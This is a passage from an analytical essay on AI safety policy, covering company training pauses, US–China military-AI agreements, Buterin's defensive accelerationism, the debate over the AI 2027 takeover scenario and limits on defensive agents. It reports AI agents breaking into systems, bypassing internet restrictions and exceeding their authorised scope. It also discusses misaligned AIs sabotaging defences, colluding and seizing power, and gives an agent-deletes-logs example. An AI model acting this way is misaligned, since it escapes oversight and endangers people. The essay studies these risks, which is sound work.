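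The company reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This outcome is the 0 in the two-state example. The reasoning may be correct, and the new policy adds safety roadmaps and risk reports. But a company that had made caution central to its identity decided it couldn't promise to be cautious alone, which is roughly what premise 4 predicts.

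Competition didn't stop OpenAI from pausing some of its training later in the year, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

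OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a much broader halt, covering training, testing and other work with tools for the company's most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, the same week. Anthropic had also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

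These were sacrifices in a market where a few weeks can matter. But OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, and AISI has since tested a successor to the shelved model. Premise 4 is about whether anyone will hold back a dangerous system before it causes harm. The shelved release is some evidence that a company will, since internal tests were enough to stop it. Pausing after an accident is useful only if people can recover from the first accident.

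On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised OpenAI would match this. Musk also expressed support. Nobody promised to slow down alone. A company loses little by accepting evaluators that its competitors don't have, but it could lose its position by slowing down.

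Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that his own company had postponed a model. In November Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him warning against a "handover" of society to AI and saying that researchers would have to leave the "default path".

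Competition among AI companies has therefore weakened their promises about the future more clearly than it has stopped them from being cautious now. This is not enough to support premise 4, which requires competitive pressure to outweigh caution even when the developer can see the danger. The pauses might become rarer if the companies' finances got worse, or if a government told them that their models were essential to national defence.

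### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China talks are a more direct test of whether rival states can limit the race. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces during a crisis. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side wanted the November talks to reduce misunderstandings, establish shared methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. The channel was still an aim in November, so it was probably not yet working.

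Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

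The military AI agreement between Trump and Xi does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. In that respect it is weaker than its predecessor. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that affirmation. The new agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

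Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The broad version would forbid existing defences, such as the guns on some warships that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. The narrow version might allow an AI to break into a foreign network to stop an attack, because nobody would call that a major action until it escalated.

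A person involved in a decision may also have little influence over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. According to AsiaOne, Bessent called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may sincerely see the restrictions as protection,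 but China has good reason to see them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind. Bessent also said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips they were still allowed to import, because China was trying to build its own.

All this fits the security dilemma, but it doesn't show that either government has put an unsafe system into service. The companies' pauses became public because the companies announced them or journalists found out. An army could cancel a defensive AI after a failed test, or deploy it anyway, and outsiders might not find out for years. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for states, but the public evidence consists mostly of their leaders' statements.

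Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing there on a written definition of a "major military action" would be a modest result, but it would give each government a specific standard it could accuse the other of violating.

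## The defensive accelerationist answer

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, aims for protection that doesn't depend on governments or anyone else keeping their promises. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it does great harm, but that people should choose which technologies to speed up, favouring those that make defence easier than attack. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", the last because some technologies would advance faster than others.

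The essay came out during a quarrel between people who wanted powerful AI as soon as possible and people who feared it would kill everyone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, remarked that well-known accounts on both sides had shared it approvingly. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, likewise thought it brought together ideas that people often see as in tension.

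Defensive accelerationism in effect denies premise 1, that stopping highly capable attackers needs a defending AI with comparable skill and wide access. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". If clean air, secure software and well-informed people are enough to stop attackers, nobody has to build a powerful defending AI that could turn against its owners.

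### The rule for choosing what to build

Under Buterin's selection rule, a technology should be more useful for building and protecting than for destroying, and it should work without giving more power to a central authority.

He defends the combination by describing what happens to people who accept only part of it. Those who spread technology widely without caring whether it favours attack may avoid a dictatorship for a while, but where attack is easy, they constantly risk a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. Those who want defence but don't mind centralised power could end up with something like Bostrom's freedom tag. Those who try to slow everything down will eventually lose out to whoever cheats.

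He also thinks that easy defence makes free government more likely, because small communities can run their own affairs only if they are hard to conquer. His examples are Switzerland, where mountains helped the country survive while its cantons kept much of the power, and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where some peoples long lived outside any state. These examples illustrate the claim more than they prove it, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and has not developed a constitution like Switzerland's.

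### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defences into four fields, two physical and two digital. The first physical field is the large-scale protection of people and infrastructure. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he values tools that would let a town live without distant suppliers. He also praises Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Starlink does well on the first part of his rule but badly on the second, because one company owns the satellites and can decide who uses them.

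The other physical field is biology, where he wants clean air, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that many places can make for themselves. Balvi, a fund he helped to set up, has insisted that the projects it pays for be open source, so that anybody can inspect and copy them. This policy is excellent for air filters but risky for a model that predicts how a virus could evolve, since attackers can copy that too. For the most dangerous biological knowledge, the two parts of the rule conflict, and a research group has to choose between spreading power and keeping the knowledge secret.

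He divides the digital world according to whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. They can when somebody breaks into a bank account, and he calls protection against such attacks cyber defence. It includes phones with a separate security chip and web browsers that keep one program from reading another's files.

Buterin uses the term "information defence" for protection in cases where people may disagree about who is attacking whom, such as when somebody posts a misleading claim about a vaccine. He likes Community Notes, the system on the social network X that displays a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. He also likes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. No official has to rule on the truth in either system, although X owns the software behind Community Notes and could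 change it.

### When the centre is the danger

Most plans to make AI safe give a lot of power to an institution, such as a government, an international consortium or a careful company. Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and gives examples from COVID-19. Governments funded research that may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

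The second example is the most convincing, because an error by central authorities gave millions of people a poor reason to neglect ventilation. The first is much weaker, since nobody has established where the virus came from. Central authorities also did some things well. The American government ordered vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, which a loose network of volunteers could hardly have afforded to do.

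Buterin has some evidence that other people share his distrust. In 2023 he ran nine small social media polls asking whether a single group should control highly advanced AI for a decade or everyone should wait ten years for it. A majority chose to wait in all nine, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The people who answer Buterin's polls probably dislike central power more than most, so the results are only weak evidence about the wider public.

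Because he prefers defence without a strong centre, Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defences should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Armour makes victims harder to hurt, while hunting means finding attackers and stopping them, so the distinction is roughly between passive and active defence. Hunting requires a system that can see everywhere and use force anywhere. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could easily take over such a system and use it to attack. The same AI would gain very little by taking over the air filters.

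Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that armour is better where it is available. But he points out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour isn't feasible. Buterin made a similar concession in 2023, writing that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour. Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree mainly about how many threats are like murder. An airborne virus is not, because clean air protects everyone in a room without any special effort from them. A coup is more like murder, because no equipment can make a country coup-proof.

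### How it answers each danger

D/acc responds to the danger of misaligned or hijacked defenders by offering tools that nobody can turn into much of a weapon. AI can still help make these tools. For example, an AI could write a program and a mathematical proof that the program lacks certain faults, and a much simpler program could check every step of the proof. The owner has to trust the checker but not the AI, and can remove the AI once the work is done.

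In September 2026 Buterin used this idea to answer the fear that AI hackers will overwhelm every defence. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes him as calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", if people change how they build software. He reasoned that if AI can prove results as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure. Almost 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, so he would lose a lot of money if he were wrong, but this also gives him a reason to reassure other investors.

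He acknowledged that "secure" is hard to define. A program might resist forged messages but leak its keys, and a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. Proofs also don't help with the old equipment in a hospital basement until somebody replaces it.

His answer to surveillance is cryptographic privacy. A passport holder could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she is a citizen of a particular country without revealing who she is. In a scenario he sets in 2042, thousands of people share readings from pocket air testers to warn one another about a new virus. Zero-knowledge proofs hide who sent each reading, and differential privacy adds small random errors to the published totals so that no one can work out an individual's data.

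This works much better for counting viruses than for the general search for plotters described earlier. The cryptography may also weaken. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin now worries about AI's effect on the systems that protect private messages and digital money. If an AI found a practical attack on a widely used encryption method, the attack could expose encrypted data that people had recorded years earlier, and replacing the method would not make that data private again.

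To address arms races, Buterin proposes limits that apply equally to everyone. He criticises export controls for assuming that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He also thinks Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a lead and then impose terms on China could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. Passive protection makes restraint less frightening, but it won't stop a state that wants to dominate others, so equal limits need enforcement.

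### Who pays when an AI causes harm?

AI safety researchers made the criticism Buterin found most compelling, which was that building better defences is reasonable if strong AI is fifty years away, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. Somebody would then have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up the useful kind. Buterin replied in January 2025 with two stopgaps, legal liability and a way to pause most of the world's AI hardware.

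Liability means victims can sue. Buterin would first hold the people who use an AI liable, because they decide what it does. Users who might have to pay for an accident would prefer tools that keep checking what they want over agents that run for days without supervision. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also extend liability to the companies that offer or develop the AI, particularly when they keep control over it.

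His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable too. If an AI broke into a poorly protected laboratory and used the machines there to make a pathogen, the laboratory would be partly liable for the damage. Owners of dangerous equipment would then have a financial reason to secure it, even if they never used AI.

Liability is limited by what the defendant owns. The developer in the dangerous-valley example could pay for only 1% of the disaster it caused. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers would demand precautions. Liability also would not deter an attacker who expects to control the courts. Buterin accepts that it does not solve the problem of armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

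### Would a hardware pause create a new centre?

Buterin would turn to the hardware pause if liability proved too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in which everyone treats the problem as an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

In the version he describes in most detail, manufacturers put a small security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into home computers. The hardware runs only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures work for every machine, so if one body refuses to sign, all the machines stop, and the signers have no practical way to exempt a favoured data centre.

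This all-or-nothing design gives the signers much less power than an ordinary regulator has. They couldn't read anyone's data, favour one company or exempt one army. But each of the three could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. A body that wanted concessions could threaten to do this, although its supporters would lose their AI too.

Ordinary failures could also cause a shutdown. If each of the three bodies failed to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − (0.999)¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidents rarer, but then no body could call a halt alone.

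A bigger danger comes from anyone who stays outside the scheme. Suppose a government secretly holds 2% of the world's AI computing power on chips without the lock. If a pause cuts everybody else's computing power by 99%, that government will have about twice as much as the rest of the world combined. If the cut is 90%, it will have about a fifth as much. Harsher pauses therefore reward cheating more, so the scheme needs very thorough inspection. Chips that companies bought before the scheme began would also have to wear out or leave service, which could take years.

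A pause would also switch off any defending AI that runs in the affected data centres. A hospital that relied on one could lose its protection while escaped agents kept running on home computers. This is a good argument for building armour first, because clean-air systems and verified software would keep working through a pause, and people could use the extra time to install more of them.

Buterin calls both proposals temporary, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. In July 2025 he still favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware. By November 2026 he seems to have lost hope of getting one, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that he now sees no prospect of slowing AI. He could consistently think that a pause would be good and that no government will agree to one, but either way his programme now depends more on the defences.

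### The argument over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several others published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast written as a story. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world with the trust of the leading company, OpenBrain, and the US government. In mid-2030 it spreads a dozen silent biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

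Buterin expects slower progress, but he accepted the timeline for the sake of argument and questioned the ending. In the story, the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay about where they were. Yet in the same story, doctors can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors into people's buildings.

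He roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings telling infected people to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles.

For measles, this is true only near the top of the range. One case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold reduction would still leave 1.2 to 1.8, enough for the disease to spread. Coverage matters even more. If the full package reached the settings where 80% of infections happen and did nothing elsewhere, transmission would fall to 0.2 + 0.8/18, or about 24% of its original level. A virus that normally spreads from one person to three others would then spread to 0.7 on average and die out, but one that normally spreads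 to 15 would still spread to 3.7.

Buterin argues that even imperfect defences could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing. He doesn't claim that humanity would win a biological war comfortably. He names three conditions for success: local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it must not persuade people that defence is unnecessary.

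To meet the last condition, he wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. An early example is Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that scans messages on the user's phone. This part of d/acc does use defensive AIs, although each has access to only one person's messages. But copies of the same model would share its flaws.

Kokotajlo replied that in this ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Decision-makers would want an adviser almost as capable as Consensus-1, but only OpenBrain and its Chinese rival could build one, and both companies' AIs are misaligned.

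Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that all the new defensive technology in the story would come from AI, and that the best AIs would be allied with one another. If a defence would block a takeover, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. Kokotajlo thinks they could easily hide this by funding an impressive range of d/acc projects and leaving out the few that would stop them.

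Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, was more optimistic. He thought OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and get a separate list from human experts. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and they could train it to stop. Davidson doubted that a real company would go to so much trouble. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could already list reforms OpenAI ought to make to limit its own power, and that few people treat the missing reforms as proof of bad faith. He accepted that this would change if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected its leaders to trust it.

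The sabotage objection is strong against defences that nobody has invented yet, but weaker against ordinary filters and masks, which engineers understand and can test with instruments that no AI controls. Verified software falls in between. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, warned that a superintelligence could exploit mistakes in the proof checker or write a proof that people misunderstand. A small checker that people finished and tested before any such AI existed would remove part of that danger, but people could still ask for a proof of the wrong thing.

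Demski also objected that a superintelligent AI need not use the weapons in the story, and would probably find a better plan than any people could think of. Kokotajlo added that stopping a plague would not be enough, since a country with perfect filters and unhackable power stations would still face a huge army of robots. Nobody can refute the claim that an unknown method exists, but it counts against every kind of defence, including a friendly AI slightly less clever than its opponent. It is therefore an argument for never letting a misaligned superintelligence be built. Kokotajlo roughly agrees, and wants countries to regulate the development of such systems together.

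They also disagree about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo thinks that friendly AIs six months behind would probably lose. Davidson replied that large-scale physical construction takes years, even for the attacker, so six months might not be decisive. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Davidson, worried that rivalry among AIs might not help at all, because several misaligned systems could overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson countered that one of them might do better by betraying the others to humans in return for a reward.

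Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, made a simpler point without having read Buterin's essay. He asked where people could find an AI that talks users out of delusions they developed while using chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments didn't stop the riskiest virus research or invest heavily in new defences. The small sums now going into clean air support his point. Anthropic's early release of its cyber model to defenders is a partial counterexample, although most of the flaws they found were still unfixed months later.

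Kokotajlo conceded that he expects real events to be messier than his story and that slower progress would leave more room for defences. He also shares Buterin's fear of relying on a single dominant AI. But he challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, and predicted that Buterin would find it hard to explain who builds the defences in time.

### Does AI favour attack and central power?

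Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose early proposal for digital money influenced Bitcoin, liked the 2023 essay but worried that AI may work against the defence, decentralisation and democracy it promotes. His example for defence is manipulation. An AI trying to persuade somebody can test many approaches and measure which succeed, so the attack is a straightforward optimisation problem. A protective AI has to tell manipulation from a good argument, and there is no agreed way to measure the difference.

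Companies grow inefficient as they get larger because their employees have different aims, hide mistakes and compete for promotion. Copies of one AI might have far fewer of these problems, which could let a single owner profitably run a much larger share of the economy and so reduce decentralisation. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 offer some support for this.

Dai's last worry is that AI may advance science and technology faster than people's ability to decide what to do with them, which would leave democracies poorly placed to make those decisions. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming because they can check the answers, but they have no similar way to check answers in philosophy or ethics.

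These are reasons for concern, but they don't prove that d/acc will fail. A government can break up even an efficient monopoly. Buterin describes a small success of this kind in Ethereum, where the share of the most popular version of the network's software fell from over 70% to under 45% because people deliberately promoted alternatives. He stresses that the market would not have done this by itself.

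He is also doubtful that many competing AIs would stay balanced. If every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, he told 80,000 Hours, the ratios between them don't change, but if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more powerful, a small lead turns into a large one. As a simple illustration, let an AI's power x grow in proportion to its square:

dx/dt = x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

Here x₀ is the starting power and t is time. If one AI starts at 1.0 and another at 1.1, then by t = 0.9 the first has reached 10 and the second 110, so a 10% lead has become an 11-to-1 lead. Nobody knows whether AI will develop like this, and shortages of chips or electricity could prevent it. But d/acc relies on the second-best AI being nearly as good as the best, so its chances of working depend heavily on which kind of growth occurs.

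### Which attackers, and how soon?

The programme is fairly strong against attackers of roughly human ability and much weaker against a superintelligence. It also addresses some of the dangers of defensive AI much better than others.

| Danger | d/acc's reply | How soon it could help | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defender turns, through misalignment or hijacking | Passive, open tools in place of powerful defenders | Some tools exist now, but wide use would take years | Strong where such tools cover the threat |
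| Operators abuse monitoring | Cryptographic privacy | Already in use for narrow tasks | Good for fixed rules, weak for general searches |
| States or companies race | Equal limits through hardware | Years, and only with a treaty | Strong if nobody stays outside |
| One AI pulls far ahead | Many AIs of similar strength | Only while the lead is still small | Weak |

The bigger problem for the physical defences is that they may take too long to build. Buterin accepted in his 80,000 Hours interview that the critics were right about short timelines, and said his own forecasts ranged from five years to five hundred. He thought that even if the timeline was five years, work on slower projects would show what a pause was for. That is reasonable, but without a pause those projects would come too late to protect anyone.

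Software could improve faster, but verifying it still requires people to agree on what it should do and to replace old hardware. In September 2026 CoinGape quoted Buterin as wanting open and verifiable systems at every level, including operating systems and hardware, which would require a very large rebuilding effort.

Buterin doesn't think defensive technology is a permanent answer to superintelligence. In 2023 he wrote that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government watches every small group with a computer, and that people using ordinary tools couldn't compete with it. His long-term hope is that people will merge with AI, first through better tools and then through devices that connect brains to computers. Most people will find this harder to accept than defences such as air filters, and whoever made the devices would have access to people's thoughts.

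So d/acc refutes premise 1 for many threats, such as airborne viruses, but not for all of them. It helps least against a misaligned AI far ahead of every rival, which is also the threat that premise 1 describes best.

### What people have funded and built

Much of the early money came in 2021, when Buterin's charitable projects received a large windfall of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. CryptoRelief used its share mainly for medical work in India, while Balvi backed research on germicidal light, air-quality monitoring in several countries, cheap tests, masks and open-source vaccines. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, opened a programme for defensive technology. It paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each new company.

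By January 2025, Buterin could cite progress on vaccines, wider interest in indoor air quality and the use of zero-knowledge proofs with government identity documents. *The d/acc Market Map* (2026) tries to catalogue the systems already in use. A catalogue can help people find a project to join or fund, but it can't show how many people the projects protect or whether they would stop a capable attacker.

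The second part of the rule makes funding harder, because a tool that nobody controls is difficult to sell. Buterin noted in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. He has spent years on ways to pay for goods that everybody can use. One is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a common fund pays whatever the donations don't cover. A project would receive $10,000 if a hundred people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave the whole $100.

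The method rewards wide support, but it became a popularity contest in which software that runs unseen in the background lost out. In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time by how much each contributed to some result. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors don't have time for, and the combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers determines the final allocation. If deep funding works, it could pay the volunteer maintainers who now face thousands of AI-written flaw reports.

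### Do official programmes meet the rule?

Governments and AI companies now describe many of their plans as defensive, but they have much larger budgets than Balvi and usually view central control differently. The table applies Buterin's rule to five of these plans.

| Programme | More useful for protection than destruction? | Works without more central power? |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's translation of old C code into Rust | Yes | Yes, once owners have the new code |
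| American screening of DNA orders | Yes | Partly, since several companies can screen but the government certifies suppliers |
| Britain's Cyber Shield | Partly, since its "red" agents are also attack tools | Partly, since each organisation controls its own agents but some responses are national |
| Anthropic's restricted cyber models | Partly, since they can attack as well as repair | No, since Anthropic and the US government vet users for the least restricted level |
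| The American plan to disrupt attackers' networks | No | Partly, since private companies would take part |

Only the DARPA programme clearly meets both parts of Buterin's rule, and it is the least like a defending AI. Anthropic's arrangement is the hardest to judge, because giving the model to everyone would spread power but also help criminals attack old software before its owners had repaired it. A strict reading of the rule would favour sharing the repairs widely and the ability to attack much less, which is difficult when one model provides both.

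Buterin has moved further from such programmes over the past year. In February 2026 he contrasted his approach with "undifferentiated acceleration" and called for models that run on people's own devices, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom.

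Buterin has most recently criticised what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that he expects this plan to concentrate decisions about AI and make even the careful laboratories distrust one another. He would rather build up defences widely, give more people access to open-weight models and split the weights of some models, presumably so that no single holder could run them.

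Open weights would keep more defenders close to the frontier, and Kokotajlo agrees that opposing open weights has become riskier. But a model that helps a small country design vaccines may also help a hostile group develop a pathogen. Splitting the weights among several holders could limit this misuse, but it would also give them a joint veto much like the one in the hardware pause.

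## Limits on what powerful defensive systems may do

Passive defences don't cover every threat, so governments and companies will probably deploy some powerful defensive AI even if Buterin's programme goes well. The institutional answer is to restrict what that AI has authority to do. This mostly targets premise 3, that a defender's skill and access would be enough for a catastrophe, because even a very skilled system can do little harm to things it can't reach.

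| Limit | Hazard it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least necessary access | A misaligned or hijacked defender does damage outside its task | Somebody has to work out what it needs and keep the list up to date |
| Advance approval only for reversible actions | A mistake causes lasting harm before anyone notices | The defender is slower when only a drastic step would work |
| Human decision on actions with wide effects | One error disables a whole organisation or country | Delay during an attack |
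| Several suppliers instead of one | A shared flaw, or one company's refusal, leaves everybody unprotected | More expense, and more systems for outsiders to hijack |
| Outside audit | A developer or operator overlooks or hides faults | Time, and outsiders who learn secrets |
| Expiry dates for emergency powers | Operators keep exceptional powers after the emergency | The powers may lapse too soon |
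| Early access for defenders | Attackers use a new capability before owners have made repairs | Somebody has to choose which defenders to help |

### Giving an agent only what it needs

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, mainly recommends giving AI agents only the access they need. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent change files on every computer so that it can install security patches. A dishonest employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the employee doesn't work in IT, and so deletes evidence. It could not have done this if the company had given it permission to install patches but not to change logs.

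A defending AI often has to watch a whole network, but it can do that without permission to change anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend focusing on where people deploy an AI, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do with them. This is sensible because an operator can look up a model's permissions, but nobody can reliably measure its hidden aims. But they expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen those permissions over time, and they warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to widen them further.

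The Five Eyes guidance also tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out much of Cyber Shield, which the NCSC announced two months after co-writing the guidance. In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was less restrictive. It called agents a potentially powerful help to cyber defenders and advised starting with lower-risk uses, then increasing autonomy as confidence grows. It did not say how much confidence is enough, and a clean record on routine alerts is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in an emergency.

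### An alarm at three in the morning

The Five Eyes guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Under such a rule, an agent that detects an intruder in a hospital with 4,000 computers could isolate one machine by itself, but it would have to ask the manager on call before shutting down the network. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs proposes a similar division in comments published by Global Security Mag. He would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and leave changes with broad or uncertain effects to people.

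The NCSC has a framework for rating the risk of defensive actions. Donald McFarlane of Xcape, another security firm, lists its factors as potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. Disconnecting an office laptop is low-risk on all of them, since it affects one person and staff can undo it in minutes. Disconnecting the computer that shows a surgeon the patient's scans is just as easy to undo, but the patient may be harmed before it is reconnected. The hospital therefore needs a list of machines that the agent may never isolate without human approval. It also needs a cap on how many other machines the agent can isolate without approval, perhaps ten an hour, because isolating 4,000 machines one at a time would still shut down the network.

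The damage from waiting an hour depends on how fast the intruder moves. In 2025, intruders tracked by CrowdStrike took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. If isolating the first machine fails and the number of captured machines doubles at that rate, the intruder has about four after an hour, but if it doubles every five minutes, the intruder has all 4,000. By then the intruder may also have encrypted the patient records and the backups, and the hospital could need months to recover.

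If a defensive system shuts down a hospital's network because of a false alarm, the shutdown itself does damage. Doctors lose access to records, scans and test results, and the hospital may have to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in medical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack.

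Let S be the harm from shutting down the network, L the extra harm an intruder does during the hour, and p the probability that the alarm is real. If the manager takes an hour but always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

- shut down at once: S
- ask first: p(S + L)

Shutting down at once is better only if p is above S / (S + L). If S is £2 million and L is £10 million, both invented figures, the threshold is about 17%. If only one such alarm in 20 is real, asking first has an expected cost of £0.6 million, compared with £2 million for shutting down at once. Money is a crude measure of harm to patients, but the comparison works the same way in any unit.

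The hospital can also reduce the cost of asking the manager first. If the manager answers in five minutes and the damage builds up steadily, L falls to about £0.8 million, and an immediate shutdown is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 71% likely to be real. Paying someone to answer the phone quickly is probably a better investment than letting the system act without calling.

An hour would have made little difference in the 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service. Criminals broke in during March and spent eight weeks inside before they encrypted the service's data. Security software detected some of their activity in that time, but nobody investigated it properly. After the encryption, the service switched off all its systems and took about four months to recover fully. An agent with permission only to isolate single machines might have prevented most of the damage.

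### When the reviewer is in a hurry

The calculations assume that the manager decides correctly, but the AI Now Institute argues that human oversight is not enough when reviewers are hurried. Its warning covers even agents that, like the hospital's, only give advice, but read material from outsiders and advise people on safety-critical decisions.

If a manager approves every request after an hour without really checking, asking first costs the hospital in the example £2.5 million on average. This is worse than having no reviewer, because the hospital still suffers every needless shutdown and also gives real intruders an extra hour. But with the same figures, the manager only has to reject more than about 26% of false alarms for asking to be worthwhile.

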